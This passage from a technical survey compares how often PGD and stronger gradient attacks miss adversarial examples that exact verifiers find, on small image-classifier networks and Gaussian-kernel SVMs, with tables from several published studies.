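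For 11 of the 12 networks, the distances were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. With about 100 images per network, the statistical test could have missed small departures from that distribution. The distances for most of the adversarially trained networks in the same study did not fit a log-normal distribution.

To illustrate how robust accuracy changes when an attack overstates every distance by 11%, suppose the distances follow a log-normal distribution with a median of 0.04 and their logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5.

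| Budget | True robust accuracy | Accuracy the attack reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| 0.04 | 50% | 58% |
| 0.08 | 8% | 12% |

The same attack is almost exact at the smallest budget but eight points too high at the median, so a small error at one budget is weak evidence that the attack finds nearly minimal distances.

The choice of budget can also reverse a comparison between networks. On the training images, one of the networks that Bosman and colleagues measured had a robust accuracy of 100% at a budget of 0.012 and 49% at 0.04, while another had 93% and 66%.

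True distances on one network poorly predict those on another. The rank correlation between two networks' distances for the same test images averaged only 0.39, where 1 means that both networks rank the images identically. Researchers therefore can't use exact distances from a small network to judge an attack on a large one. The choice of images also matters, because Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that the distributions of distances on MNIST differ significantly between classes in most cases.

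### When exact search is infeasible

When the true minimum is unknown, the attack's distance can at best be compared with a certified lower bound. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* made this comparison for ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, using bisection to find both the PGD distance and the lower bound. The lower bounds came from three linear relaxations of the network. The tightest required solving separate linear programs to bound every hidden unit. The paper's experiments took more than 22 CPU-years in total.

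On MNIST, the distances PGD found were 1.5 to 5 times the lower bounds on the true minimum for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and less than 1.5 times for networks with certified training. On CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 1.5 and 2 for every network. Even the tightest relaxation closed little of the gap between PGD's distances and the lower bounds.

Even a perfect attack would leave some gap between the distance it finds and the distance the relaxation certifies as safe. In the one-input network with three hidden units from the first section, the closest adversarial examples to an original input of 0.2 lie just above 1.33, so the minimum adversarial distance is 1.13. PGD with restarts and bisection finds this distance once one run starts to the right of the peak at 1. The relaxed linear program, without any splitting, proves safety only up to a distance of 0.9. The true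 minimum is 1.26 times this bound, and the whole difference comes from the relaxation.

On trained networks, both the attack and the relaxation can contribute to the gap between their results. The same paper includes MNIST networks with certified training, for which an exact solver determined whether each image could be broken within a fixed budget. On the network trained and tested with a budget of 0.1, PGD broke 13.4% of the images, 14.5% could be broken, and the tightest relaxation could not rule out an attack on 17.2%. The images PGD missed accounted for about a quarter of the gap between PGD and the relaxation. On a network of the same design trained and tested with a budget of 0.3, the three figures were 57.3%, 59.9% and 60.2%, and the images PGD missed accounted for almost all of the gap.

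Marro and Lombardi's measurements suggest that most of the larger gaps in distance come from the relaxation. If the distances PGD finds are typically about 11% above the minimum, that excess can explain only a small part of a ratio between 1.5 and 5. This is an inference, because the two studies used different networks and attack settings.

### Inputs and networks outside the comparison

The ratio of an attack's distance to the true minimum measures the attack's error on one input, whereas a successful attack shows only that the input is vulnerable. But the ratio exists only for inputs that the solver finished, and these are not a random sample, because the solver mostly finished searches where an adversarial example was nearby. For the ordinary network of Carlini and colleagues under L-infinity, the attack's distances averaged 0.042 on the 38 finished searches. The average over all 90 implies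 an average of about 0.078 on the 52 unfinished ones.

When Reluplex timed out, Carlini and colleagues kept the shortest distance it had found. The average reduction over all 90 searches was 6.0%, compared with 11.6% for the finished ones. The true minimums may be shorter than the distances found before the timeouts, so the true average reduction is at least 6.0%, and the lower figure doesn't mean that the attack did better on the cases that timed out.

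The share of missing inputs also varies greatly between networks. In Marro and Lombardi's study, MIPVerify proved the optimum for every image on one CIFAR-10 architecture, but for only 56% on another after ordinary training. Adversarial training made exact search easier in Carlini and colleagues' experiments, while Bosman and colleagues found that it generally made verification require more computation. A comparison between two networks can therefore rest on differently selected images unless it uses only those that the solver finished for both, as the test of adversarial training above did.

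No such ratios are available for large networks. Marro and Lombardi's largest network had about 80,000 parameters, and they warn that their results may not carry over to other data or other defended models. All their networks had ordinary or adversarial training. None used a defence designed to make gradients useless, and PGD's error against such a defence could be far larger than 11%.

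## Neural networks: adversarial examples that the attack missed

The ratios in the previous section don't convert directly into an error in robust accuracy, because an overstated distance matters only when the true distance is within the budget and the overstated one is not. To measure the error, researchers fix a budget, run PGD and an exact solver on the same test images, and count the images for which only the solver finds an adversarial example. This count, divided by the number of test images, is the amount by which PGD overstates robust accuracy. If the solver runs out of time on some images, this amount can only be given as a range.

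### Eleven networks checked with MIPVerify

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* reports such counts for nine MNIST networks and two CIFAR-10 networks, all under the L-infinity norm. For one MNIST network and a perturbation budget of 0.1, MIPVerify found adversarial examples for 438 of the 10,000 test images (4.38%) and proved that the other 9,562 had none. The 438 include 189 images that the network mislabelled even when unperturbed. PGD found adversarial examples for 411 images, missing 27, so its estimate of robust accuracy was 0.27 percentage points too high. Checking the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

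In the next table, "error" is the share of test images that an attacker can make the network mislabel, including those it mislabels anyway. The last column gives the share of these images that PGD missed, excluding those that the network mislabels without an attack.

| Network and training | Budget | Error found by PGD | True error | Overstatement (points) | Breakable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
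| MNIST, convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0.27 | 11% |
| Same design, certified | 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 1.14 | 18% |
| Same design, certified | 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 3.09 | 21% |
| Same design, certified | 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 9.76 | 43% |
| Same design, trained on PGD examples | 0.1 | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 0.11–3.11 | at least 3% |
| MNIST, larger convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 0.11–0.12 | at least 7% |
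| Same larger design, certified | 0.3 | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 4.42–4.49 | at least 34% |
| MNIST, two layers of 200 units, trained on PGD examples | 0.1 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 0.71 | 12% |
| MNIST, one layer of 500 units, another certified method | 0.1 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 2.85–19.30 | at least 28% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 1.61–1.97 | at least 15% |
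| CIFAR-10, residual, certified | 8/255 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 0.77–1.08 | at least 18% |

On all eleven networks, MIPVerify found adversarial examples for every image that PGD broke and for others that PGD missed. Where the exact robust accuracy is known, PGD overstated it by between 0.27 and 9.76 percentage points.

Overstating robustness by a few points can distort a comparison between networks. At a budget of 0.3, PGD makes the larger convolutional network look 3.0 points more robust than the smaller one, but the true difference is 1.6 or 1.7 points. At a budget of 0.1, PGD finds nearly equal errors for the two smaller convolutional networks, 4.11% for the one with certified training and 4.10% for the one trained on PGD examples. The true error is 4.38% for the first and between 4.21% and 7.21% for the second, so the solver's results don't show which is more robust either.

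A solver that runs out of time can also find adversarial examples for fewer images than PGD does. On the first network in the table, MIPVerify with the free solver GLPK found them for 3.50% of the images, while PGD found them for 4.11%.

### Which images PGD misses

An appendix to *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* covers the networks in the first four rows of the table. It groups the breakable images by their true minimum adversarial distance, in steps of 0.01, and gives the share of each group that PGD broke with one random start per image. PGD was very successful on images with a small minimum distance, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached the budget.

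The appendix's intuition is that when the closest adversarial example is well within the budget, adversarial examples probably fill more of the allowed region, so a random start is more likely to lie in the basin of attraction of one of them. The size of the adversarial region can't be the whole explanation, though, because on a two-class linear model PGD succeeds from every starting point, however small that region is. The falling success rate therefore also reflects the shape of these networks' scores, since following their slopes does not lead to the adversarial region from every starting point.

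PGD also did worse on networks trained for larger budgets, even on images with the same minimum distance. The networks differed in both training and budget, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the larger search region and how much from the network itself.

More restarts would have found some of the missed examples. Gowal and colleagues ran PGD with 200 steps and 10 random restarts on MNIST networks trained with bounds from interval arithmetic, then ran an exact solver with a time limit. They counted every undecided image as breakable, so the difference between the solver's error and PGD's is the most that PGD could have missed. This difference was 0.12 percentage points at a budget of 0.1, 0.58 at 0.2, 1.93 at 0.3 and 4.54 at 0.4. These networks differ from those in the table, so restarts may not fully explain the smaller differences, but here too the difference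 grew with the budget.

### One missed image

Gowal and colleagues examined one failure in detail, the missed image mentioned earlier. It is a handwritten 8, number 1,365 in the MNIST test set. The network has four convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and it was trained to be robust within an L-infinity budget of 0.1. After 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, the network still labelled the worst image PGD had found within that budget "eight". A mixed-integer solver found another image within the same budget that the network labelled "two".

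The loss was plotted on a plane through the original image to see why PGD missed the solver's adversarial example. One axis runs towards PGD's best point and the other towards the solver's example. The allowed region appears as a diamond on this plane, and the adversarial examples occupy only one corner of it.

One obstacle was the length of the steps, which can make the attack bounce between the edges, as a small example shows. Let the input have two coordinates, u and v, with an L1 budget of 1 around the origin, so that the allowed region is also a diamond. The score is

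f(u, v) = 0.9 + 2|u| + v

It is 0.9 at the origin and negative only near the bottom corner, (0, −1), where it is −0.1. A ReLU network can compute it exactly, since |u| = max(0, u) + max(0, −u). Start PGD at (0.1, −0.5) with steps of Euclidean length 0.2. To the right of the vertical axis the attack moves down and to the left, and to the left of the axis it moves down and to the right. Each step overshoots the axis, and after a few steps the attack alternates between two points on the lower edges:

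- (−0.045, −0.955), with a score of 0.03
- (0.045, −0.955), with a score of 0.03

The attack never reaches a negative score, no matter how long it runs. With steps of 0.1, however, it succeeds, because it alternates between points only 0.022 from the axis, where the score is −0.03. This score is convex, so the attack fails only because of the length of its steps.

On the handwritten 8, the direction of the gradient was another obstacle. Over much of the diamond, it led towards PGD's best point instead of the corner with the adversarial examples. Shorter steps don't help, because they follow the same slope more closely. The attack has to start where the slope leads to the corner, and none of the ten random starts led there. The plot covers only two of the 784 directions in which the image can change, so it makes this explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

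### How much a stronger attack recovers

A miss by one version of PGD may reflect its settings more than any limit of gradient search. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, started from a far more expensive baseline. They ran three attacks under L-infinity on all 10,000 test images for each of eight networks:

- PGD aimed at each wrong class in turn, with 1,000 steps and 500 random restarts
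- PGD with the same number of steps and restarts, but from starting points chosen to give varied outputs
- AutoAttack, a fixed combination of attacks by Croce and Hein

They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on the images for which the attacks had found no adversarial example. If the verifier could not prove an image safe, they called it a "hard instance". They ran a new attack, BaB-Attack, on the hard instances, using branch and bound to search for adversarial examples.

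BaB-Attack searches over patterns of active and inactive hidden units instead of moving through the input space. Exact verifiers do this too, but they have to rule out every region, so they usually split the region with the worst bound next, which produces a wide, shallow search tree. An attacker needs only one adversarial example, so BaB-Attack goes deep into the tree quickly.

1. Run PGD and keep a pool of near misses, points where the correct class only just wins.
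2. Split on several hidden units at once and use α,β-CROWN to bound the score in every resulting region.
3. Discard regions with a positive lower bound. Pick some of the others at random, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and split them further.
4. Give the most promising regions to a mixed-integer solver. To shrink its task, also fix the units on which most of the near misses agree.
5. In parallel, take a near miss and keep most of its units as they are, but let the solver choose the state of the units on which the near misses disagree.
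6. Add any new near misses to the pool and repeat.

In the three-unit network from the first section, descent from 0.2 stops at 0.5, on the border of the piece where only the first unit is on. If the solver in step 5 keeps the first unit on and may choose the state of the other two, it finds the adversarial example at 1.5, although the score rises on the way there.

The next table gives the results. It leaves out images that the network mislabelled without any change.

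| Network | Budget | Broken by the three attacks | Proved safe | Hard instances | Broken by BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 1,576 | 8,171 | 47 | 20 |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 2,271 | 6,746 | 616 | 32 |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 1,664 | 4,748 | 151 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 1,643 | 4,965 | 265 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 2,069 | 4,435 | 914 | 6 |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 4,207 | 900 | 1,207 | 26 |
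| CIFAR-10 G | 2/255 | 1,071 | 5,015 | 0 | not run |
| CIFAR-10 H | 8/255 | 463 | 2,243 | 1 | not run |

Networks G and H come from the MIPVerify study, and their accuracies and budgets match the two CIFAR-10 rows of the earlier table. In that study, PGD broke 909 of the images that G labelled correctly. The three stronger attacks broke 1,071, and α,β-CROWN proved all the others safe, so the stronger attacks missed nothing. On H, PGD broke 359 images, while the stronger attacks broke 463 and missed at most one. Existing attacks could therefore break nearly all the vulnerable images that the study's PGD attack missed on these two networks. The comparison doesn't show that PGD alone could have broken them, because AutoAttack also contains attacks of other kinds.

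The other six networks were adversarially trained, and the strong attacks did miss examples on these networks. BaB-Attack broke 88 of their 3,200 hard instances. This lowers the measured robust accuracy by 0.01 to 0.32 points, depending on the network, which is much less than most of the gaps in the MIPVerify table.

These figures are lower bounds on what the attacks missed, because 3,112 images remained undecided. On network F, the three attacks alone give a robust accuracy of 21.1%. BaB-Attack lowers this to 20.8%, but the verifier proved only 9.0% of the test images safe. The true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 9.0% to 20.8%, so the attacks may have overstated it by 0.3 to 12 points. On network A, the overstatement is between 0.20 and 0.47 points.

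Other attacks found adversarial examples for few of the 3,200 images. Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and uses no gradients, succeeded on 7. AutoAttack, with settings that use more computation, succeeded on 2. A general-purpose mixed-integer solver, with the same limit of one hour per image, succeeded on 56, all for networks where BaB-Attack succeeded on at least as many.

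On network B, a version of BaB-Attack that only searched down the tree found adversarial examples for 6 images. Fixing the units on which the near misses agree raised this to 10, while adding the search around individual near misses raised it to 31. So most of the examples BaB-Attack found shared much of their activation pattern with points that gradient attacks had already reached. Zhang and colleagues report that restarting PGD from those points did not help, because PGD or a stronger attack had already optimised them.

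BaB-Attack often needs minutes per image, compared with seconds for a gradient attack, and it relies on the verifier's bounds to guide the search, so it does not extend this kind of test to very large networks. Zhang and colleagues intend it for networks that verifiers can handle but for which some images stay undecided.

### Adversarial examples planted on purpose

On the undecided images, nobody knows whether the attack missed an adversarial example. One way to avoid this problem is to build a network with an adversarial example at a known place.

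By hand this is easy. Choose a point c within the L-infinity budget of the original input, and let the score be

f(x) = 1 − 2 max(0, 1 − Σⱼ|xⱼ − cⱼ|/w)

The score is −1 at c and exactly 1 at every point whose L1 distance from c is w or more. With ten input features and w equal to the L-infinity budget, the score has a slope in at most 1/10! (about one part in 3.6 million) of the allowed region. PGD never moves if it starts outside this part. Exact search, however, finds c without splitting, because the first relaxed linear program reaches its minimum of −1 there.

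A constant score would make an evaluator suspicious because every gradient would be zero. *SoundnessBench* (2024) instead plants adversarial examples by training 26 networks to mislabel points chosen in advance. Several strong attacks then search for adversarial examples, and a planted point counts as hidden only if they all fail. Twenty-two of the networks have at least seven hidden points.

The hidden points tend to lie very close to the decision boundary. For the benchmark, this distance was estimated by running PGD in reverse, from a planted point towards the nearest input that the network labels correctly. PGD gives only an upper bound, so the true distance may be even shorter. A point this close to correctly labelled inputs is a small target for an attack, in at least some directions.

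The MIPVerify study had suggested a related way to deceive an evaluator, by training a network so that as many of its adversarial examples as possible lie just inside the budget. PGD would miss many of them, and the network would look robust. Being close to the edge of the budget is different from being close to the edge of a wrongly labelled region. An adversarial example can lie just inside the budget but deep within a wrongly labelled region that continues beyond it, or well inside the budget but in a very thin region.

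*SoundnessBench* is mainly meant to test verifiers. Every case has an adversarial example, so a verifier that reports a proof of robustness must have a bug. Ordinary benchmarks rarely allow such a test. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), they usually lack a known answer for difficult cases, so a claim that no violation exists is hard to check when no tool finds one. The competition included a version of *SoundnessBench*, proposed by the team that develops α,β-CROWN, in which every case has a violation and some are deliberately hard for PGD to find.

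PGD's results on these planted points don't show how often it misses adversarial examples on ordinary networks, because training put the points there and the benchmark counts as hidden only those that the attacks failed to find. If PGD was one of the attacks used to select them, its failure rate on them is 100% by construction. The planted points do show that training can produce networks that have adversarial examples which several strong attacks all fail to find. An evaluator who receives a network from someone with a reason to make it look robust therefore can't assume that its adversarial examples are as easy to find as those of an ordinarily trained network.

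## Experiments on Gaussian-kernel SVMs

No published study appears to have run both PGD and exact search on the same Gaussian-kernel SVM. Marro and Lombardi made this comparison on small MNIST networks and found that PGD overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by 11%. For SVMs, most of the evidence comes from running different attacks on the same kind of model. If a second attack breaks inputs that the first did not, the first overstated robustness by at least that much.

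### Pulling the search out of flat regions

Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF malware filters worked markedly better, on a Gaussian-kernel SVM as well as on neural networks, with a term that draws the search towards known legitimate files. With this term, the attacker minimises

f(x) − λp(x)

where p(x) estimates how densely known legitimate examples surround x, and λ is the weight of that estimate. The estimate is itself a sum of bumps, one for each known legitimate example, and the attacker chooses their width. Wide bumps have a usable slope in places where the SVM's own bumps have almost none.

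The two-point SVM from the first section, with a positive bump at 0 and a negative one at 3, shows the effect. Suppose the attack starts at −0.5, and the attacker knows of a legitimate example at 3 and uses p(x) = exp(−|x − 3|/3). At the start, the slope of the score is 0.78 and the slope of p is 0.10. With λ = 5, the attack still moves left and stops near −1.4, where the score is 0.14. With λ = 10, the slope of the density term is larger than that of the score, so the attack moves right and crosses the boundary at 1.5.

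The attacker has to find a suitable λ by trial and error. A large λ pulls the search towards legitimate examples, even when a closer adversarial example lies elsewhere.

### Kernel precision and the success of gradient descent

Han and Rubinstein measured how the success of gradient descent depends on γ. They trained SVMs to distinguish two MNIST digits, using the examples of those digits from a set of 10,000 images, and then tried to turn each digit into the other.

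The attack differs from standard PGD in that it starts at the original image, has no random restarts and, in the main experiments, has no perturbation budget to project onto. It follows the gradient for at most 30 steps and succeeds if the SVM mislabels the image by then. At step t, the pixel with the largest gradient changes by between 5√t and 10√t grey levels out of 255, so the steps grow as the attack goes on. The limit is 30 steps because longer attacks succeeded more often but changed the images so much that a person would easily notice.

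The table gives the percentage of images on which the attack succeeded. For the digits 5 and 7, the fourth column of results is for γ = 0.1.

| Attack | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.025 | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.125 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 into 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 36.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 into 1 | 94.1 | 54.8 | 17.0 | 15.2 | 12.9 |
| 3 into 4 | 100 | 94.5 | 53.4 | 14.8 | 5.3 |
| 4 into 3 | 100 | 100 | 82.5 | 11.8 | 1.6 |
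| 5 into 7 | 100 | 97.0 | 71.1 | 41.8 | 6.2 |
| 7 into 5 | 100 | 100 | 91.1 | 15.5 | 2.3 |

The SVMs classified between 98.6% and 99.8% of unchanged test images correctly, so a user choosing γ by accuracy alone would have little reason to prefer any one value. Yet a small change in γ could sharply change the attack's success rate. When the attack tried to turn 1s into 2s, its success rate fell from 90.1% at γ = 0.1 to 68.9% at 0.11 and 36.3% at 0.125. The SVMs with γ = 0.5 also used a much weaker penalty on training errors than the others, but Han and Rubinstein report that this setting had much less effect than γ.

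They attribute the failures to nearly flat regions and to slopes that lead away from the boundary. The direction of the slopes was probably the main problem on these images, because their step rule rescales even a small gradient to a fixed step size.

On the same SVM, the attack's success rate can differ greatly between the two directions. At γ = 0.05, the attack turned every 1 into a 2 but only 17% of the 2s into 1s. The constant b in the SVM's score may explain part of this difference. Far from all support vectors, the Gaussian terms approach zero and the score approaches b, so the SVM assigns that whole region to one class. An attack that ends up there succeeds only if that class was its target.

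The section on local search used an example with bumps at 0 and 2, γ = 1, b = 0 and an original input of −0.2. Descent moved left to −1.7 and failed. With b = −0.1, the same leftward path reaches an adversarial example just beyond −1.5. With b = 0.1, descent ends at a score of 0.16 and fails, although adversarial examples still exist on the right, from about 1.07 to the budget's limit of 1.3.

The same pattern appeared on USPS, a collection of handwritten digits from envelopes, but at smaller values of γ. The success rate for turning 0 into 1 fell from 100% at γ = 0.001 to 25.3% at 0.01 and 3.6% at 0.1. These γ values are not directly comparable with those for MNIST, because USPS pixels range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. Doubling the range multiplies every squared distance by four, so γ = 0.01 on USPS has the same effect as γ = 0.04 on MNIST's scale. The decline was more gradual on a collection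 of spam and ordinary emails, where the success rate for making ordinary emails look like spam fell from 61.7% at γ = 0.2 to 9.9% at γ = 100.

### Predicting failure from the support vectors

Han and Rubinstein looked for a way to predict these results without running an attack. They calculated the share of one class's support vectors that lie within a Euclidean distance of 2/√γ of a support vector of the other class. When this share is small, the gap between the classes is wide compared with the Gaussian bumps, and the attack should fail to cross it.

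The share and the success rate fell together in most experiments. For 1 into 2, the share was 100% at γ = 0.05, 68.4% at 0.1, 35.0% at 0.125 and 0.1% at 0.5, and the success rates were 100%, 90.1%, 36.3% and 1.5%. But for 5 into 7 at γ = 0.1, the share was 0.2% and the attack succeeded on 41.8% of images, while for 1 into 0 on USPS at γ = 0.06, the share was 98.3% and the attack succeeded on 8.0%. Some correlation is also expected by construction, because the threshold 2/√γ shrinks as γ grows. The share is therefore only a rough predictor of whether this attack will succeed, and the attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists.

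### Adding L1 and L-infinity limits

A 30-step attack with no limit on the perturbation can change an image a great deal, so Han and Rubinstein repeated some runs with two limits at once. On MNIST, the total L1 change had to stay below 39.2, an average of 0.05 per pixel, and each pixel had to change by less than 0.3.

| Attack | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.05 | γ = 0.125 (0.1 for the first and last pairs) |
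|---|---|---|---|
| 1 into 2 | 99.5 | 92.7 | 30.4 |
| 2 into 1 | 27.2 | 8.4 | 9.8 |
| 3 into 4 | 34.5 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| 4 into 3 | 44.4 | 24.3 | 6.1 |
| 5 into 7 | 48.8 | 24.2 | 25.7 |
| 7 into 5 | 51.6 | 22.8 | 7.1 |

Success rates still fell as γ rose, with small reversals for 2 into 1 and 5 into 7. Even at γ = 0.01, most of the attacks now failed on about half of the images or more. An attack ended as soon as it reached one of the limits, whereas PGD would have projected the image back into the allowed region and continued, perhaps along the edge to an adversarial example. These success rates are therefore lower bounds on the share of breakable images, but they may be well below what PGD would achieve with the same limits.

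On USPS, with an L1 limit of 76.8 and an L-infinity limit of 0.6, the attack's success rate at turning 1 into 0 was 100% at γ = 0.01, 29.5% at 0.03 and 8.8% at 0.06. Without these limits, the rate at γ = 0.06 was 8.0%. Extra limits can't make an otherwise identical attack succeed more often, so some other setting must have differed slightly between the runs.

### A better direction for the same attack

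A low success rate at large γ could mean that the SVM is robust or that the attack is poor. Han and Rubinstein's experiments with all ten digits help to distinguish these explanations. Each SVM computed one score per class and predicted the class with the highest score. At γ = 0.05, lowering the highest score by gradient descent succeeded on about 92% of MNIST images. At γ = 0.5, it succeeded on only about 24%, although this SVM was more accurate (94.8%, compared with about 87% at γ = 0.05).

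They then replaced the top score f₁ with the ratio f₁/f₂, where f₂ is the second-highest score. On five SVMs with γ = 0.5, trained on separate sets of images, descent on the ratio succeeded on every image tested. The average L1 change was about 17.7, roughly the same as for plain descent on the 24% of images where it worked. The ratio attack also succeeded on every image at every other γ they tried between 0.01 and 10. So the SVMs with large γ did have adversarial examples, at distances that plain descent could have covered.

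The gradient of the ratio has the same direction as

∇f₁ − (f₁/f₂)∇f₂

when f₂ is positive. Lowering the difference f₁ − f₂ would give both gradients equal weight. The ratio gives the runner-up's gradient more weight the further the runner-up is behind, which makes up for the tiny slope of a distant bump.

For two single bumps the effect is exact. If f₁ is a bump centred at a, and f₂ a bump of the same height and width centred at b, then

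f₁/f₂ = exp(2γ(a − b)·x + γ(‖b‖² − ‖a‖²))

The exponent is linear in x, so the ratio has no local minimum, and descent always moves in the direction from a to b. For example, if bumps at 0 and 3 with γ = 1 are now the scores of two classes in a larger problem, then at x = −0.5 the top score has a slope of 0.78 and the runner-up a slope of only 0.00003. Descent on either the top score or the difference therefore moves left. The ratio is exp(9 − 6x), which decreases as x increases, so descent on the ratio moves right from every starting point. In a trained SVM, each class score is a sum of many bumps with positive and negative weights, plus a constant, so the ratio can have traps too.

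Han and Rubinstein argue that the difference of scores fails in the same way as the top score, but they report no experiment with it. This matters for PGD because a margin loss is such a difference, and the gradient of cross-entropy has nearly the same direction when only two classes have appreciable probability. Standard PGD started at the original image could therefore fail on these SVMs too, and only random starts would give it a chance to avoid this.

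Another of their experiments supports this interpretation. They used the ratio to build adversarial examples on one of the five SVMs and tested them on another. Between 65% and 72% fooled the second SVM, even though the attack had never used its gradients. Plain descent with full access to an SVM of the same kind had succeeded about 24% of the time. When an attack that doesn't use a model's gradients does much better than one that does, the model probably has gradient masking.

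### Where the ratio attack fails

| Model | Plain descent | Ratio attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SVM with γ = 0.5 | about 24% | 100% |
| USPS, SVM with γ = 0.5 | 38.2% | 71.2% |
| MNIST, network of 600 Gaussian units | 79.9% | 74.1% |

In the last two rows the second-highest score was always negative, so lowering the ratio of the top score to the second-highest could strengthen the correct class. For example, with scores of 0.6 and −0.2 the ratio is −3. Raising the top score to 0.7 lowers the ratio to −3.5, which counts as progress. The attack can recover if the second-highest score rises above zero during the search, because the ratio then works as intended.

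A negative score also made it hard to turn other digits into a 0. Many of the successful attacks started from a 6, so Han and Rubinstein tried first turning the image into a 6, which always worked, and then aiming for a 0. This doubled the overall success rate.

The ratio can't be used to attack a two-class SVM, because the second score is the negative of the first, so the ratio is always −1 and its gradient is zero. The two-digit experiments therefore have no second attack to check their results. At γ = 0.5, the SVM that resisted 98.5% of the attempts to turn a 1 into a 2 may be robust in general or only against the attack used. The ten-class results make the second explanation more plausible, but they come from a different SVM and so don't prove it.

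### Tuning PGD on kernel SVMs

In *Massively Parallel Evasion Attacks and the Pitfalls of Adversarial Retraining*, Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2024) used PGD with an L-infinity budget to attack SVMs with linear, polynomial and Gaussian kernels. Most of their data was artificial, with two classes of normally distributed points near opposite corners of a hypercube. They also used a dataset of network-intrusion records and one of Twitter accounts. They scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1.

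Meyers and colleagues ran every combination of eight budgets from 0.001 to 1, five step sizes from 0.0001 to 1, four numbers of steps from 1 to 1,000, and four batch sizes, for a total of 640 attacks per model. The error that an attack caused had a correlation of 0.54 with its step size, 0.34 with its budget and 0.18 with its running time. The strongest attacks often needed few steps. They conclude that choosing a good step size strengthens an attack more than extra computation does.

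Part of the correlation comes from the choice of grid. Under the usual L-infinity step, ten steps of 0.0001 move a feature by at most 0.001, so raising the budget above 0.001 has no effect. Many of the smallest step sizes were bound to fail for this reason, and a grid without them would probably give a lower correlation. The low figure for running time also mixes good settings with bad ones, so it doesn't show that extra steps are useless once the step size is right. Still, the result agrees with what Croce and Hein found on networks, where PGD with 1,000 steps of any fixed size did worse than an attack that adapted its step size.

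The Gaussian-kernel SVMs were the most resistant, with attacks becoming effective only at a budget of about 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for the other two kernels. Attacks alone cannot show how much of this is due to a more distant boundary and how much to a harder search. A grid search over step sizes can correct a bad step size, but every attack on the grid followed the same kind of gradient, so a misleading gradient would send them all in the wrong direction.

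### Comparing SVMs with neural networks

Yadav and colleagues tested far more kernel machines than any earlier study and concluded that kernel machines are more robust than ordinarily trained neural networks. Their main datasets were Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters) and QMNIST (a reconstruction and extension of MNIST), with smaller tests on CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They used L-infinity and L2 budgets. For the main comparisons, they ran both fixed-step PGD and AutoPGD and kept the lower of the two accuracies.

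The next table shows the robust accuracy (%) of a Gaussian-kernel SVM and LeNet, a small convolutional network, under L-infinity attacks. SPSA, mentioned below, is a gradient-free attack.

| Data and budget | SVM, PGD | SVM, SPSA | LeNet, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 | 89.6 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 2/255 | 82.4 | 86.9 | 74.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 8/255 | 50.7 | 77.3 | 26.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20/255 | 8.3 | 50.2 | 0.2 |
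| KMNIST, 0 | 93.1 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| KMNIST, 2/255 | 91.0 | 92.4 | 94.2 |
| KMNIST, 8/255 | 83.0 | 90.1 | 87.3 |
| KMNIST, 20/255 | 49.5 | 83.4 | 57.6 |
| KMNIST, 40/255 | 3.9 | 58.9 | 4.1 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the SVM has higher measured robustness than LeNet from a budget of 1/255 upwards, with a lead of nearly 24 percentage points at 8/255. On KMNIST, it trails LeNet at every budget Yadav and colleagues tested except the largest, 55/255, where both are close to zero. The KMNIST figures do not support the general claim that Gaussian-kernel SVMs outperform LeNet. The paper also gives the SVM's KMNIST accuracy at 40/255 as 16.2% in one place and 3.89% in another, and only the higher figure would put it clearly ahead of LeNet.

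The training method mattered more than the kernel. Like a Gaussian-kernel SVM, kernel logistic regression with a Gaussian kernel scores an input by a weighted sum of Gaussians, but it chooses the weights by minimising cross-entropy instead of the SVM's loss. On KMNIST, at a perturbation size of 40/255, its accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 28.0% for LeNet with adversarial training. For the median KMNIST image in a sample of 423, the smallest perturbation the attacks found was nearly twice as large for kernel logistic regression as for adversarially trained networks.

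Both distances are upper bounds. The factor of nearly two between them would disappear only if the factor by which the attacks overstate distances were almost twice as large on the kernel machine as on the networks. That would be a very large error compared with those found by exact search on small networks. But nobody has measured the error on a kernel machine, and on Han and Rubinstein's SVMs, changing the attack's direction raised its success rate from 24% to 100%.

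Another weakness is that Yadav and colleagues used cross-entropy loss for all their attacks, including AutoPGD, although Croce and Hein had found that a margin loss made attacks on neural networks stronger. No one appears to have published a comparison of the two losses on Gaussian-kernel SVMs.

### The check with a gradient-free attack

To look for gradient masking, Yadav and colleagues repeated the attacks with SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. SPSA needs only the model's outputs. It draws a random vector Δ whose entries are +1 or −1, evaluates the loss L on both sides of the current point, and estimates the gradient as

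((L(x + aΔ) − L(x − aΔ)) / 2a) Δ

where a is a small distance. They averaged 16 such estimates for most models and 32 for kernel logistic regression, then took a step as in PGD.

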